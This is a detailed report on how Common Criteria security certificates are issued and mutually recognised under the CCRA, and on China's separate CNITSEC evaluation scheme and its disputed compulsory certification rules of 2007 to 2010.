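# China's and Russia's Security Evaluation Schemes outside the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

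## How security certificates are issued and recognised between states

The Common Criteria are an international standard, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of information technology products such as firewalls, databases and the chips in passports and bank cards. A ministry that buys a firewall can rarely check the maker's claims itself. Under the standard, an independent laboratory examines the product, and a certification body, in most countries part of the state, decides whether to issue a certificate. Thirty-six states accept one another's certificates, within limits, under a non-binding agreement called the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). China and Russia have adopted the standard but remain outside the agreement and certify products through their own bodies.

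The United States and China face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. If either government is ever to rely on the other's assurance that an AI laboratory can protect its models from theft, someone has to examine the laboratory, and the government receiving the assurance has to trust the examiner.

### From a vendor's claims to a certificate

An evaluation starts from a document called the security target, in which the vendor identifies the product and version and sets out the security functions it claims for them. In all but the simplest evaluations, the vendor must also derive those claims from the threats the product should withstand and from assumptions about where customers will use it. The rest of the evaluation is based on this document, so if a firewall vendor leaves out the remote administration console, the laboratory has no reason to attack the console and the certificate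 does not cover it.

Vendors can write their own claims or take them from a protection profile, a set of security requirements for one type of product. Profiles make certificates comparable, because two firewalls that passed against the same profile met the same requirements, while two vendors who each wrote their own claims may have promised quite different things. The source of a profile matters a good deal for recognition. Some profiles come from a single government. Others, known as collaborative protection profiles, come from international technical communities that the CCRA's management committee has endorsed. Such communities exist for network devices and firewalls, disk encryption, databases and biometric systems.

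The vendor then engages a laboratory approved by the certification body. The evaluators draw up a work plan, read the design documents and user guidance, run their own tests, repeat some of the vendor's, and look for vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. When they find a problem, they write an observation report, and the vendor has to resolve it. They present their conclusions to the certification body in technical reports.

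The certification body reviews this work rather than repeating it. Its certifiers read and comment on the security target and the technical reports, meet the evaluators where something is unclear, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. If they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate and a certification report. CCRA members use a procedure called *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) to test a new scheme, meaning a state's whole system of rules, laboratories and certification body. *Conducting Shadow Certifications* shows the kinds of records that certification produces: work plans, observation reports, certifiers' comments, minutes of meetings and internal technical records.

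A buyer who trusts the certificate therefore depends on the laboratory's skill and independence, the certifier's review of the laboratory's reports, and the rules that bind both. A foreign buyer depends on the same laboratory and certifier but has less chance of knowing whether they did their jobs.

### What the assurance levels measure

Certificates often carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL), a grade from 1 to 7. The current edition of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines each level as a package of requirements for what the vendor must supply and what the evaluators must do. Each level above the first includes the requirements of the level below it, or stricter versions of them.

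| Level | Official name | What the level adds | Attacker considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of the product as customers receive it, with its guidance documents | None specified; a search of publicly known vulnerabilities |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and the vendor's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Controls on the development environment, fuller test coverage | Basic |
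| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design and the implementation itself | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions, a more structured architecture | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal representations of the design, complete independent confirmation of the vendor's tests | High |

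The grade measures how thoroughly a product was evaluated, not how secure it is. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme tells its customers that a higher level means more extensive verification of the claims, which may themselves be modest. For example, Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, the public list of certificates, lists two builds of Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 database engine certified by the Spanish certification body, one at EAL4 with an addition in September 2023 and a later one at EAL2 with the same addition in May 2024. The second evaluation was shallower, but that does not mean the software had become weaker.

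Cost explains much of the spread. An EAL1 evaluation is meant to be possible without the developer's help. The standard's drafters consider EAL4 the highest level at which a vendor can probably afford to have an existing product line evaluated. Above EAL4, the vendor more or less has to design the product with the evaluation in mind, as makers of smart-card chips regularly do. The few EAL7 certificates go to very simple devices. Two of those on the list in June 2024 were for data diodes, hardware that lets information pass in only one direction.

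EAL4 is also the first level that requires the vendor to show its source code. Up to EAL3, evaluators work from specifications, design descriptions and tests. From EAL4, the vendor must make available what the standard calls the implementation representation for all of the product's security functions. This is the form from which the product is built, which for software is the source code. At EAL4 the evaluators analyse only a subset of it. EAL6 adds a complete mapping between the code and the design, and EAL7 adds testing at the level of the implementation.

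A software company submits its code to an approved laboratory, and certification bodies in the CCRA must have procedures to ensure that their laboratories keep commercial secrets. A government that later recognises the certificate does not need to see the code. This is one of the main attractions of recognition for a software company, because its code is inspected once, in one place, by people it has engaged.

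### Sharing a standard and accepting results

States can share the standard, the evaluation method, or the acceptance of results, and it is easy to run these together.

The standard, ISO/IEC 15408, provides a common vocabulary of requirements and levels. Any state can adopt it without asking permission, because the agencies of twelve states that hold the copyright jointly with ISO and IEC have expressly permitted its reuse in national adoptions. They have also long supported reuse of the text in modified form. This is how China and Russia came to have national versions without joining the CCRA. The CCUF, an association of Common Criteria users, makes the point about China in *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, which lists the CCRA's members and adds that other nations may also use the standard.

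The method is a separate document, ISO/IEC 18045, known as the Common Evaluation Methodology, which sets out what an evaluator must do to check each requirement. Two laboratories could agree on what "resistance to a basic attacker" means and still reach different verdicts on the same firewall because one spent a day attacking it and the other a month. A shared method reduces such differences but cannot eliminate them, since finding vulnerabilities depends on the evaluators' skill and persistence.

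A state can adopt the Common Criteria on its own, but other states will accept its certificates only if they trust its evaluations. When the Japanese government accepts a French certificate, for example, it relies on a French laboratory and a French agency to assess a product that no Japanese evaluator has examined. Two states may therefore use the same standard and evaluation methods and still not accept each other's certificates. The CCRA was designed to organise this trust between states.

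### The terms of the Recognition Arrangement

The agreement goes back to May 2000, when agencies from Australia, Canada, France, Germany and several other countries signed CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000). The members replaced it with a new text in 2014, which took effect on 8 September of that year according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. (The BSI is Germany's federal office for information security and runs the German scheme.)

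The arrangement's stated purpose is as much economic as it is about security. On the Common Criteria portal, the members say that a buyer should be able to procure or use a certified product "without the need for further evaluation", so that a vendor can pay for one evaluation and sell in every member state. This is reasonable only if the members have grounds for confidence in one another's judgements, and in the 2014 text they state the need for trust between the participating governmental organisations. Most of the other provisions are meant to build that trust or to limit the damage where it fails.

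Article 3 of the arrangement lets a member decline to recognise a certificate when it is considering using the product to protect classified information. Members can therefore refuse even close allies' certificates for the uses where a hidden flaw would hurt them most. Under Article 18 the arrangement has no legal force, so neither vendors nor other members can sue a member that refuses a certificate. A state that recognises a foreign certificate neither endorses nor guarantees the product.

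Members recognise a certificate in full if it follows a collaborative protection profile, in which case its assurance requirements may come from levels up to EAL4. Without such a profile, they recognise certificates only up to EAL2 and treat any at EAL3 or above as equivalent to EAL2. In either case, a certificate may also cover the vendor's procedures for fixing flaws after sale.

For example, in April 2023 Germany's BSI certified genuscreen 8.0, a firewall from the German company genua, at EAL4 with several additions. Its entry on the portal's list of Common Criteria certificates gives the level and the additions but mentions no profile, so it is assumed here to follow no collaborative one. The evaluators will have had access to the source code. One of the additions is the vulnerability analysis that normally belongs to EAL5, which considers an attacker of moderate ability. Under the CCRA,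 however, a Japanese ministry would count the firewall only as a product whose evaluators saw design information and test results and looked for weaknesses that a basic attacker could use. The ministry may give the German work more weight, but its government has made no commitment to do so. Other agreements may go further. European states have one called SOG-IS, whose parameters differ from those of the CCRA, and any two states can make a bilateral agreement.

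This ceiling matters for any comparison with China and Russia because, outside the collaborative profiles, members have committed to accept results only up to a level at which the standard does not require evaluators to examine source code. If a laboratory did examine the code, its findings receive no extra credit. The thirty-six member governments have made no broader general commitment, although many are allied, they share a standard and a method, and they have worked on mutual confidence for a quarter of a century.

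Vendors adapt to this by having the same product certified in more than one way. In October 2021, Canada certified Fortinet's firewalls running version 6.2.7 of their operating system at EAL4+. Three months later it certified the same version against a protection profile, presumably because different customers wanted different certificates.

### How a state gets in

Article 9 of the 2014 text of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement requires the unanimous consent of existing members before a new one can join. Any of the thirty-six members can therefore keep an applicant out, including Ukraine, a member since June 2025.

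Members are either consuming or authorising. Consuming members recognise certificates but issue none, so they need no laboratories or certification body. When Cyprus joined in July 2025, its Digital Security Authority said the country would recognise Common Criteria certificates for products and protection profiles. Authorising members also issue certificates that the others recognise, and must meet much stricter requirements. A state must first spend some time as a consuming member because, according to a CCRA policy paper that goes back to 2006, a new scheme needs experience of running evaluations and of how the arrangement works before anyone can sensibly test it. Poland joined as a consuming member in December 2018 and became an authorising member in February 2023.

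Existing members test the applicant by watching it carry out a trial certification, which they call shadow certification. The applicant writes to the chair of the management committee and agrees to pay the visiting team's full costs, whether or not it passes. It offers at least two evaluations for review and provides a full description of its scheme in English, covering who controls the certification body and on what legal basis, how it approves laboratories, how it settles disagreements, and how it protects commercial secrets.

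Two of the documents an applicant must submit concern national law. One describes how national laws, regulations and official obligations affect evaluations and the recognition of certificates. In the other, the applicant states that it is not subject, or about to become subject, to any law that would give its own products an unfair advantage or "otherwise frustrate the operation or intention of the CCRA". A state whose law favours domestic suppliers, or obliges its certification body to serve other purposes, would have some difficulty signing that statement.

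The team has at least two experts, each with two or more years' experience as a certifier, and other CCRA members may send observers. The experts begin reading about four weeks before the visit and then have two weeks on site. The CCRA procedure entitles them to all the evaluation documents that the certification body used, and they may sit in on meetings between certifiers and evaluators. They judge whether the certifiers exercised real oversight, for instance whether a certifier noticed when a technical report failed to support its conclusion, but they do not redo the laboratory's work.

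The procedure makes allowances for secrecy during such a visit. If a document is too sensitive for the visitors, the scheme can prepare a sanitised copy. If security rules bar some of the visitors from the building, the team should avoid splitting into those who may enter and those who may not. These arrangements are workable between states that broadly expect to get along, but they depend on the host wanting the visitors to see enough. The procedure has no provision for a visitor who suspects that the sanitised copy leaves out the important part.

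After the visit, the team reports its findings. The applicant has six months to fix any problems the team found, and the management committee then votes on admission. Members reassess each issuing scheme about every five years, in what the arrangement calls voluntary periodic assessments.

These checks test procedure and competence. A visiting team can establish that a certification body reads its laboratories' reports carefully, but it has no good way to establish that the body would refuse a government request to overlook a specific flaw in a product. Members can judge that only from their general opinion of one another.

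### The members

The September 2026 version of Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists eighteen authorising and eighteen consuming members. The authorising members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. The consuming members include Austria, Israel, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and, since 2025, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus. The membership extends beyond the Western alliance. India and Pakistan, for example, have both agreed to accept certificates from the same German or American laboratories. Pakistan has also agreed to recognise Indian certificates, but it issues none for India to recognise.

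States can also move from issuing certificates to only recognising them. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. In a statement on the Common Criteria *News and Events* page, its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, that British demand for certificates was limited, and that a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. Britain still recognises other states' certificates. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, gave up its issuing role in 2021.

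Many of the bodies that represent these states are part of the defence and intelligence establishment. The American scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, has its address at the Department of Defense in Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency is based. Canada's scheme is part of the Communications Security Establishment, its signals intelligence agency. Spain's certification body is part of the national intelligence centre, under the Ministry of Defence, and Sweden's is part of the agency that buys equipment for the armed forces. Greece takes part through its National Intelligence Service, and Pakistan through its Ministry of Defence. Turkey and Israel, by contrast, take part through their national standards institutions, and Poland through a research institute.

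When the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement began in 2000, signals intelligence agencies signed for Australia, New Zealand and Canada, and the security division of the defence command signed for Norway. Such agencies have a clear conflict of interest, because an organisation that breaks into foreign computers may prefer that certain flaws remain unfixed. The members know this and still recognise one another's certificates, so a certification body's ties to an intelligence service have not been enough to keep a state out of the arrangement.

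## China's evaluation scheme on the GB/T 18336 standard

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a state body in Beijing, evaluates firewalls, smart cards, databases and operating systems against the Chinese version of the Common Criteria. It uses the same seven assurance levels as the members of the Recognition Arrangement, and most of the steps are similar to those in a German evaluation. However, CNITSEC both tests the products and issues the certificates, and according to accounts from outside China, it is part of the country's civilian intelligence service.

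### Four editions of the standard

China first published GB/T 18336, its national version of ISO/IEC 15408, in 2001, a year after the first members signed the Recognition Arrangement. It revised the standard in 2008, 2015 and 2024. This history comes from the foreword to the current part on assurance requirements, *GB/T 18336.3-2024* (2024).

The 2015 edition took effect in January 2016. *GB/T 18336.2-2015* (2015), the part on security functions, declares itself identical to the international text of 2008, as does the part on assurance. The Chinese edition of 2008 must have followed an older international text, because the 2015 foreword lists as new several passages that are also in the 2008 international text, including a chapter on products assembled from separately evaluated components. China's standard was therefore behind the international one for about seven years.

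The delay has since shortened. China issued the current edition on 25 April 2024, and it took effect on 1 November of that year. All five parts are identical to the 2022 international text. The companion standard on evaluation methods, GB/T 30270-2024, is also identical to its international equivalent, which Code of China's *GB/T 18336.2-2024 Cybersecurity technology* (2024) gives as ISO/IEC 18045:2022. Standards labelled "identical" may still contain small editorial changes. In Part 3, for example, the drafters adjusted the title to match other Chinese standards and added a list of abbreviations. The definitions of the assurance levels moved from Part 3 to a new Part 5, as in the international text.

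SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists all five parts of GB/T 18336 and the evaluation method in *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026). A month later, ISO/IEC published *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of Part 1 of the international standard. The 2022 text of that part, and China's copy of it, are therefore one edition out of date.

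The delay may be shorter partly because Chinese experts now help write the international text. China has been a participating member of the responsible ISO/IEC committee since 2004, according to SESEC (2025). The Korean survey *CC 평가 인증 기술 ISO/IEC 국제 표준화 동향* reports that the committee added experts from China and South Africa to the editors of the next edition at a meeting in Berlin in November 2017, bringing the total to thirteen. China therefore helped write the standard that the arrangement's members use, although it is not a member.

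The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, which organisations may choose to follow, whereas GB alone marks a mandatory one. In June 2022 only one of China's 339 national standards on information security was mandatory, according to *Update on the IT Security Standards in China* by atsec, an international evaluation company with an office in the country. But a recommended standard can be hard to avoid. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, a 2018 brief from the American think tank CSIS, explains that a ministry or state-owned company may write the standard into its procurement terms, a regulation may refer to it, or private customers may refuse to buy without the matching certificate.

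### The bodies that share the work

More than twenty organisations drafted the 2024 edition of Part 3, and the list of drafters is a fair guide to who matters in the Chinese system. CNITSEC comes first, followed by the national accreditation service and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Universities and vendors, including Huawei and Honor, appear further down.

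In *China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center* (2017), CNITSEC says it has worked under a central government mandate since 1998. It evaluates products, whole systems and engineering projects, and assesses the qualifications of security companies and professionals. It also maintains the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD), a catalogue of known flaws in software and hardware, and publishes a magazine. It claims to have evaluated thousands of Chinese and foreign products and systems.

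The general rules for certification come from a national system supervised by the Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA). In 2001 the State Council, China's cabinet, merged the agency that supervised product quality at home with the one that inspected goods at the border. That August, a notice on the merged agency's functions and staffing, the General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发国家质量监督检验检疫总局及国家认证认可监督管理委员会国家标准化管理委员会职能配置内设机构和人员编制规定的通知* (2001), put CNCA, under the merged agency, in charge of certification and accreditation. CNCA leaves the accreditation of individual laboratories and certification bodies to the China National Accreditation Service (CNAS). Here too, CNAS works from international norms. In December 2010 it accredited atsec's Chinese office under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories.

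China has a second certification body, which is easy to confuse with CNITSEC. It began in 2006 as the Information Security Certification Center of China (ISCCC) and is now called the China Cybersecurity Review Technology and Certification Center (CCRC). Eight government bodies, including CNCA, authorised it to certify products, management systems and services. According to atsec, it does this partly to meet the requirements of the cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017.

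A state regulation required vendors of computer security products to get a licence from the public security authorities before selling them, according to *中国网络安全等级保护制度理解与实施(英文版)*, an English-language book on how China grades information systems by the protection they need. The police ministry published its implementing measures on 28 June 1997. The government set out how the grading system should work in a 2004 notice, DigiChina's *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System*, which it addressed to provincial police departments, the bureaus that protect state secrets, and the offices responsible for encryption and for computerisation.

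A separate agency, the State Cryptography Administration, regulates encryption. In March 2025, it and the market regulator jointly extended the catalogue of commercial encryption products subject to certification, according to SESEC.

A firewall that encrypts traffic may involve CNITSEC, CCRC, the police and the cryptography administration. In most CCRA member states, a single body issues the Common Criteria certificates and represents the state in the arrangement. A foreign government that wanted to recognise Chinese certificates would first have to decide which body's certificates to accept. CNITSEC's would be the most obvious choice, because they use the assurance levels of the international standard.

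### A firewall goes through CNITSEC

CNITSEC's *信息技术产品分级评估业务白皮书* (2017), a white paper on graded evaluation, describes the procedure for certifying a product, such as a firewall at EAL4. It dates from the time of the 2015 standard, so some details may have changed since. CNITSEC accepted applications for all seven levels and for enhanced versions such as EAL4+.

The company sends in an application form, and CNITSEC's staff return it with comments if anything is missing. Once they accept it, the company signs an agreement and pays a fee that depends on the level and the product's complexity. CNITSEC's instructions for applicants, *信息技术产品测评申请提交说明* (2021), require the company to submit the form both on sealed paper and on a disc, and the technical documents also on a disc. When the laboratory calls, the company delivers at least two firewalls for testing.

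The documents begin with a security target, as in any Common Criteria evaluation. The first chapter of CNITSEC's writing guide for this level, *分级文档编写指南 EAL4* (2017), follows the international outline. From EAL4 upwards, the company must also submit the source code that implements the security functions. The 2021 instructions do not list the code among the required submissions, so the company and the centre presumably arrange access separately.

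A team at CNITSEC then reads the documents and sends them back for correction until they are fit to use. After that it draws up an evaluation plan for the level requested and assesses the security target, the design, the user guidance, the company's development practices, its tests and the product's vulnerabilities.

The evaluators also test the firewall itself. They redesign and run a sample of the company's own test cases to see whether the security functions work as claimed. They then attack the firewall, looking for what the white paper calls obvious exploitable weaknesses in the intended environment. This is a modest description for EAL4, where the standard has evaluators consider an attacker of enhanced-basic ability, but it may just be loose wording in a text that covers all levels. For products with performance requirements, CNITSEC adds speed and capacity tests based on published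 internet benchmarks. These measure whether the firewall can carry the traffic and provide little evidence of whether it can keep an intruder out.

When the evaluators find a problem, they write an observation report and the company signs it. If testing reveals a technical fault, the company can have the product tested again at extra cost or give up its claim to an evaluation under the contract. About 70 per cent of the way through the evaluation, the evaluators visit the company to check how it controls versions of the product, delivers them to customers and protects its development environment. They inspect records and premises and talk to staff.

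CNITSEC's published reference times cover the period from the project start notice to the technical report, and exclude the initial acceptance and the final review.

| Level | Working days | Site visit | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 20 | No | No |
| EAL2 | 40 | No | No |
| EAL3 | 60 | Yes | No |
| EAL4 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| EAL5 | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | No figure | Yes | Yes |

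For the firewall, this means a little over four months. The team writes its technical report, a panel of experts reviews it, and CNITSEC registers the product, issues the certificate and announces the result on its website and in its magazine. The certificate is valid for three years. To keep it, a company must apply for a new evaluation before the three years are up.

Most of the procedure described so far resembles that of a CCRA member. The main difference is that CNITSEC's evaluators belong to the same organisation as the offices that accept applications and issue certificates, whereas a CCRA scheme separates the laboratory from the certification body. The expert panel provides some check on the evaluators, but the white paper does not explain who sits on it or whether it can overrule them. CNITSEC calls itself an independent third party that represents no commercial interest. That may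 well be true, but it concerns independence from vendors, and a foreign government would worry more about independence from the Chinese state.

This also means that in China the source code goes to a state body rather than to a laboratory hired by the company.

In a heading advertising its evaluations, CNITSEC promises national authority and international recognition. Below the heading, it claims only that the results have a basis for international recognition, because GB/T 18336 is identical to the international standard and the evaluation methods are those used internationally. This argument is correct but incomplete, because members of the arrangement also inspect one another's certification bodies at work.

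### CNITSEC and the Ministry of State Security

CNITSEC describes itself as "approved and authorized by the Chinese central government" and mentions no ministry above it. Its earlier white paper on testing information systems, *信息系统安全测评业务白皮书* (2008), similarly refers to approval by the central authorities, and defines the centre's function as analysing vulnerabilities and assessing risks.

Accounts from outside China identify CNITSEC as the public name of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and say that this bureau manages much of the ministry's hacking abroad. CNITSEC's descriptions of itself do not address these claims.

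The mandate the centre published in 2017 lists vulnerability analysis and risk assessment first and product evaluation second. The centre reports having completed hundreds of national security reviews, and it has developed a risk assessment procedure for the Communist Party, government departments, critical infrastructure and large state-owned companies. In 2008 its services included remote penetration testing, in which its staff try to break into a client's systems over the network.

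Each of these tasks is legitimate and necessary, but their combination is a problem for foreign vendors. The organisation that examines a vendor's firewall source code also specialises in finding flaws, runs a national catalogue of them and advises the state on its own defences. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw in the code, CNITSEC can tell the vendor, publish it or keep it for the state. If CNITSEC is indeed part of the Ministry of State Security, the ministry would be the obvious user of any flaw kept for the state.

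The Canadian and Spanish certification bodies have a similar conflict of interest, since they belong to intelligence agencies. CNITSEC differs from them, at least in degree, in two ways. Canada and Spain openly acknowledge which agency their certification bodies belong to, whereas CNITSEC names no parent ministry. In the member states, the code also goes first to a laboratory, which may be a private company. An intelligence agency with authority over a laboratory may still be able to obtain a client's code from it, but doing so would involve people outside the agency and raise the risk of exposure.

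### The stated reasons for a national scheme

In a short Chinese preamble to its description of itself, CNITSEC argues that information technology has become a strategic technology that reaches into everything, and that security products are so sensitive that they directly affect the state's security and economic interests. It says governments everywhere have responded with standards, testing and certification to control how such products are developed, made, sold, used, imported and exported. It names the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that have already built such systems.

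The page is dated 2017, but its reasoning goes back to at least 2001. *Central China Establishes Info Security Test Center* (2001), a November news item on the site of CERNET, China's education and research network, reported the opening of a regional testing centre in Hunan. It described the national centre's purpose in almost the same words as the page, as strict and effective control over the research, production, sale, application, import and export of security products. The item calls the national centre the State Test Center for Information Security Products and dates it to 1997. CNITSEC gives 1998 as its own founding year, but the shared wording suggests that the two are the same organisation or closely related.

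According to the news item, China set up the national centre in line with international rules to meet the demands of joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), a motive the preamble leaves out. China joined in December 2001, a few weeks after the item appeared. Membership would make it harder to keep foreign products out by other means, and a testing scheme based on an international standard is easier to defend to trading partners than a purely Chinese one. This explanation is inferred from the timing, because the item does not specify the demands.

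An American diplomatic cable, available through WikiLeaks (2008), describes a meeting on 6 May 2008 with Liu Weijun, CNCA's chief technical supervisor, about China's plans for compulsory certification. Liu told the American side that safeguarding information security was in China's economic, social and political interests, and that the plans complied with WTO rules and international practice. The cable is a summary written for Washington, so his exact words are uncertain, but the argument is close to that of CNITSEC's preamble, which also appeals both to China's interests and to what other countries do.

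By 2017 the emphasis had shifted somewhat. CNITSEC's white paper from that year lists several purposes of graded evaluation, including removing hidden security problems, helping customers choose and bringing order to the market. It also says evaluation should promote products that are "secure and controllable", especially in fields that concern national security. No assurance level corresponds to "controllable". CSIS points out that Chinese regulators may consider a domestic company's product more controllable simply because no foreign government can influence the company. CNITSEC's 2021 submission instructions reflect the same shift, offering a separate test, alongside graded evaluation, of whether a product is the applicant's own original development.

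In both its preamble and its 2017 white paper, CNITSEC argues that the state should control products that matter to its security. Neither document contains any criticism of the quality of foreign evaluations, and the argument would hold even if every German or American certificate were faultless. The eight countries cited as examples in the preamble all belong to the Recognition Arrangement. CNITSEC took from them the idea that a government tests what its country buys, but left out their acceptance of one another's tests.

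### China and the Recognition Arrangement

It is unclear whether China ever tried to join the arrangement. There is no known public record of a Chinese application, or of an official Chinese statement for or against joining. This is weak evidence that China never tried, because a government can ask members privately about joining and then drop the idea without announcing it.

The one documented approach came from Europe. In May 2010 the European Chamber of Commerce in China held a conference call with members of SOG-IS, the European recognition agreement. According to the European Chamber's notice, *Conference Call with Members of SOGIS-MRA regarding China's Information Security Policies* (2010), the call covered coordinating future cooperation on China's information security policies and inviting China to join the Common Criteria arrangement. The participants agreed to meet again on 28 June,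 joined by EU states that belonged only to the wider arrangement. The notice shows that some Europeans wanted China in the arrangement in 2010, but not that they sent an invitation, and no Chinese answer is known.

China would have gained something by joining the arrangement. CSIS argues that Chinese companies suffer from having to build one set of products for domestic standards and another for international ones, and a recognised Chinese certificate would at least spare them a second evaluation. But they can already get recognised certificates from other countries. Oppo had phones certified in Sweden and Huawei in Italy in 2021 and 2022, with atsec as the evaluation laboratory, and the arrangement covers these certificates whether or not China is a member.

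Joining would also have required China to accept American and German certificates, within the arrangement's limits, without a new evaluation by CNITSEC. China would have started as a consuming member, so CNITSEC's own certificates would not at first have been recognized abroad. These terms were unattractive to the scheme's founders, who wanted control over imported security products.

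## China's compulsory security approvals and the disputes over them

Companies apply to CNITSEC for an assurance level by choice or at a customer's request. In August 2007, China proposed requiring vendors to obtain a Chinese certificate before selling any of thirteen kinds of security product in the country. The United States and the European Union objected, and in 2009 China limited the requirement to government purchases. In 2017, the Cybersecurity Law brought back much of the original plan.

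### The thirteen regulations, 2007 to 2010

Members of the WTO notify one another of planned technical regulations that may affect trade, so that other governments can comment before the rules are final. CNCA, the Chinese agency in charge of certification, notified other members of 13 regulations at once, one for each type of product, including firewalls, secure routers, secure databases and operating systems, backup systems, anti-spam software and tools for detecting intruders. In March 2008 CNCA announced that compliance would become compulsory on 1 May 2009.

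The leaked cable that reports Liu Weijun's defence of the plan (Embassy Beijing, 2008; copy available online) also gives the American account of the talks that followed. Timothy Wineland, a deputy assistant US trade representative, met CNCA, the commerce ministry and the encryption regulator in Beijing that May.

Wineland objected mainly to the scope of the plan, arguing that no country required security certification for commercial products. Six American industry associations had already sent CNCA their comments. Their members feared they would have to develop separate product lines for China, and said they had never faced compulsory testing on such a scale. European companies made similar complaints, according to *China drops controversial ‘trade barrier’ for IT products*, a report from Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. EICTA, a European trade body whose members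 included Microsoft, Cisco and Intel, accused China of creating "unnecessary obstacles to international trade" and said it had given no legitimate reason for the rules.

The timetable was another problem. Certification involved factory visits and tests in government-approved laboratories, and Out-Law estimated that the process would take 100 days or more. Wineland cited American government figures of 4 to 24 months and $80,000 to $350,000 for comparable testing. A year before the deadline, CNCA had not yet published the implementing rules. Liu conceded that this left little time to prepare and said CNCA would consider changing the dates.

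Wineland also warned that publishing final rules would turn a technical disagreement into a political one. Both sides remembered a dispute that began in 2003, when China tried to impose its own encryption standard for wireless networks. China suspended that standard indefinitely after foreign protests. In September 2008 Vice Premier Wang Qishan promised to delay the final regulations while Chinese and foreign experts continued to talk. A month later, in the WTO paper *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2008), the United States welcomed the promise but asked whether the deadline of 1 May 2009 still applied.

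CNCA responded on 29 April 2009, two days before the deadline, by postponing the requirement for a year and limiting it to products sold to the government (McDonald, *China scales back IT disclosure demands*, Associated Press, 2009). The notice was so vague about the narrower scope that many vendors expected the rules to apply as widely as before. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons noticed a single sentence that hinted at the change and asked CNCA, which confirmed it. The US Trade Representative, Ron Kirk, called the change "a step in the right direction" but still objected to the rules for government purchases.

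The two sides then had to settle which buyers counted as the government. In October 2009 the European Communities submitted a paper to the same committee, which the WTO circulated as *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2009), asking China to confirm that the rules would not apply to state-owned companies in energy, telecommunications, banking and insurance. State agencies and state-linked companies were the biggest buyers of information technology in China, so if those companies had to buy certified products, foreign vendors would gain much less from the change than the announcement implied.

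Limiting the rules to government purchases also made them harder to challenge. A separate WTO treaty, the Government Procurement Agreement, requires governments to treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally when they buy for themselves. China had not signed it, which McDonald (2010), in *US, Europe press China to drop tech security rule*, identified as a key obstacle to any legal case. China still had not joined in October 2025, according to *2026 NTE and Section 1377 Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government from TIA, an association of telecommunications manufacturers. It had made its sixth and most recent offer to join in 2019.

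American and European officials asked for another postponement in late April 2010. The EU's trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, said the requirement "has no real base in reality". This time China does not appear to have agreed. An undated guide for European companies, the EU SME Centre's *Are there other certification/license requirements for IT products?*, still lists a certification for 13 types of information security product. It is unclear how strictly Chinese agencies enforced the rules after 1 May 2010, or whether state-owned companies had to follow them.

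### How far the Common Criteria parallel holds

Wineland asked Liu whether companies would have to hand over their source code. According to the cable, Liu replied that every product above a certain assurance level would have its source code reviewed. He said this was equivalent to the Common Criteria, which in his account required this above EAL4.

This description of the standard is nearly right, except that the requirement starts at EAL4 itself. CNITSEC's evaluations follow the same rule. Liu would have had the stronger argument if the dispute had been only about what evaluators examine at a given level.

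Under the Common Criteria, a vendor normally chooses the evaluation level, so one that does not want to show its source code can apply for EAL2 and sell to customers who accept that. In a compulsory scheme, the regulator sets the level, and a vendor that refuses loses the market. The effect of the Chinese plan therefore depended on the level required for each type of product, which Liu did not specify in the cable's account. Firewall vendors, for example, would have had to show their source code to stay in the market if the rule required EAL4, but not if it required EAL3.

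According to Chinese officials' description, the parallel does not hold for encryption. Qiang Zhijun, a director at the encryption regulator, told Wineland that secure databases, secure operating systems, secure routers and smart-card operating systems would all need source code review before certification. She mentioned no minimum assurance level. Four dedicated laboratories would carry out the review, in addition to CNCA's tests. She said vendors could use foreign algorithms if these were public and passed the tests, but she also called the 13 product types "the first batch".

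American companies complained that every Chinese testing laboratory was affiliated with the government, and they worried about their trade secrets. In member states of the Recognition Arrangement, they could have used a private laboratory. Trade groups also told McDonald in 2010 that the panels reviewing foreign products included employees of rival Chinese companies. If the trade groups were right, foreign vendors had good reason to withhold their code from those panels, regardless of what the standard required.

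Suppliers also said that some countries banned sales of a security product to banks and certain other customers once its maker had revealed sensitive details, such as encryption code, to Chinese regulators. A vendor that sold to the Chinese government could therefore lose bank customers elsewhere.

The complaint about standards is harder to judge. The companies said that CNCA relied only on Chinese standards, some of them out of date, and that foreign firms had no part in drafting them. Liu said China's requirements drew in many ways on the international standards behind the Common Criteria. Both could be right, because GB/T 18336 followed the international text, but at that time with a long delay. The embassy also noted that many of the standards for the 13 product types were still unavailable, so foreign companies could not check how closely those standards followed international ones.

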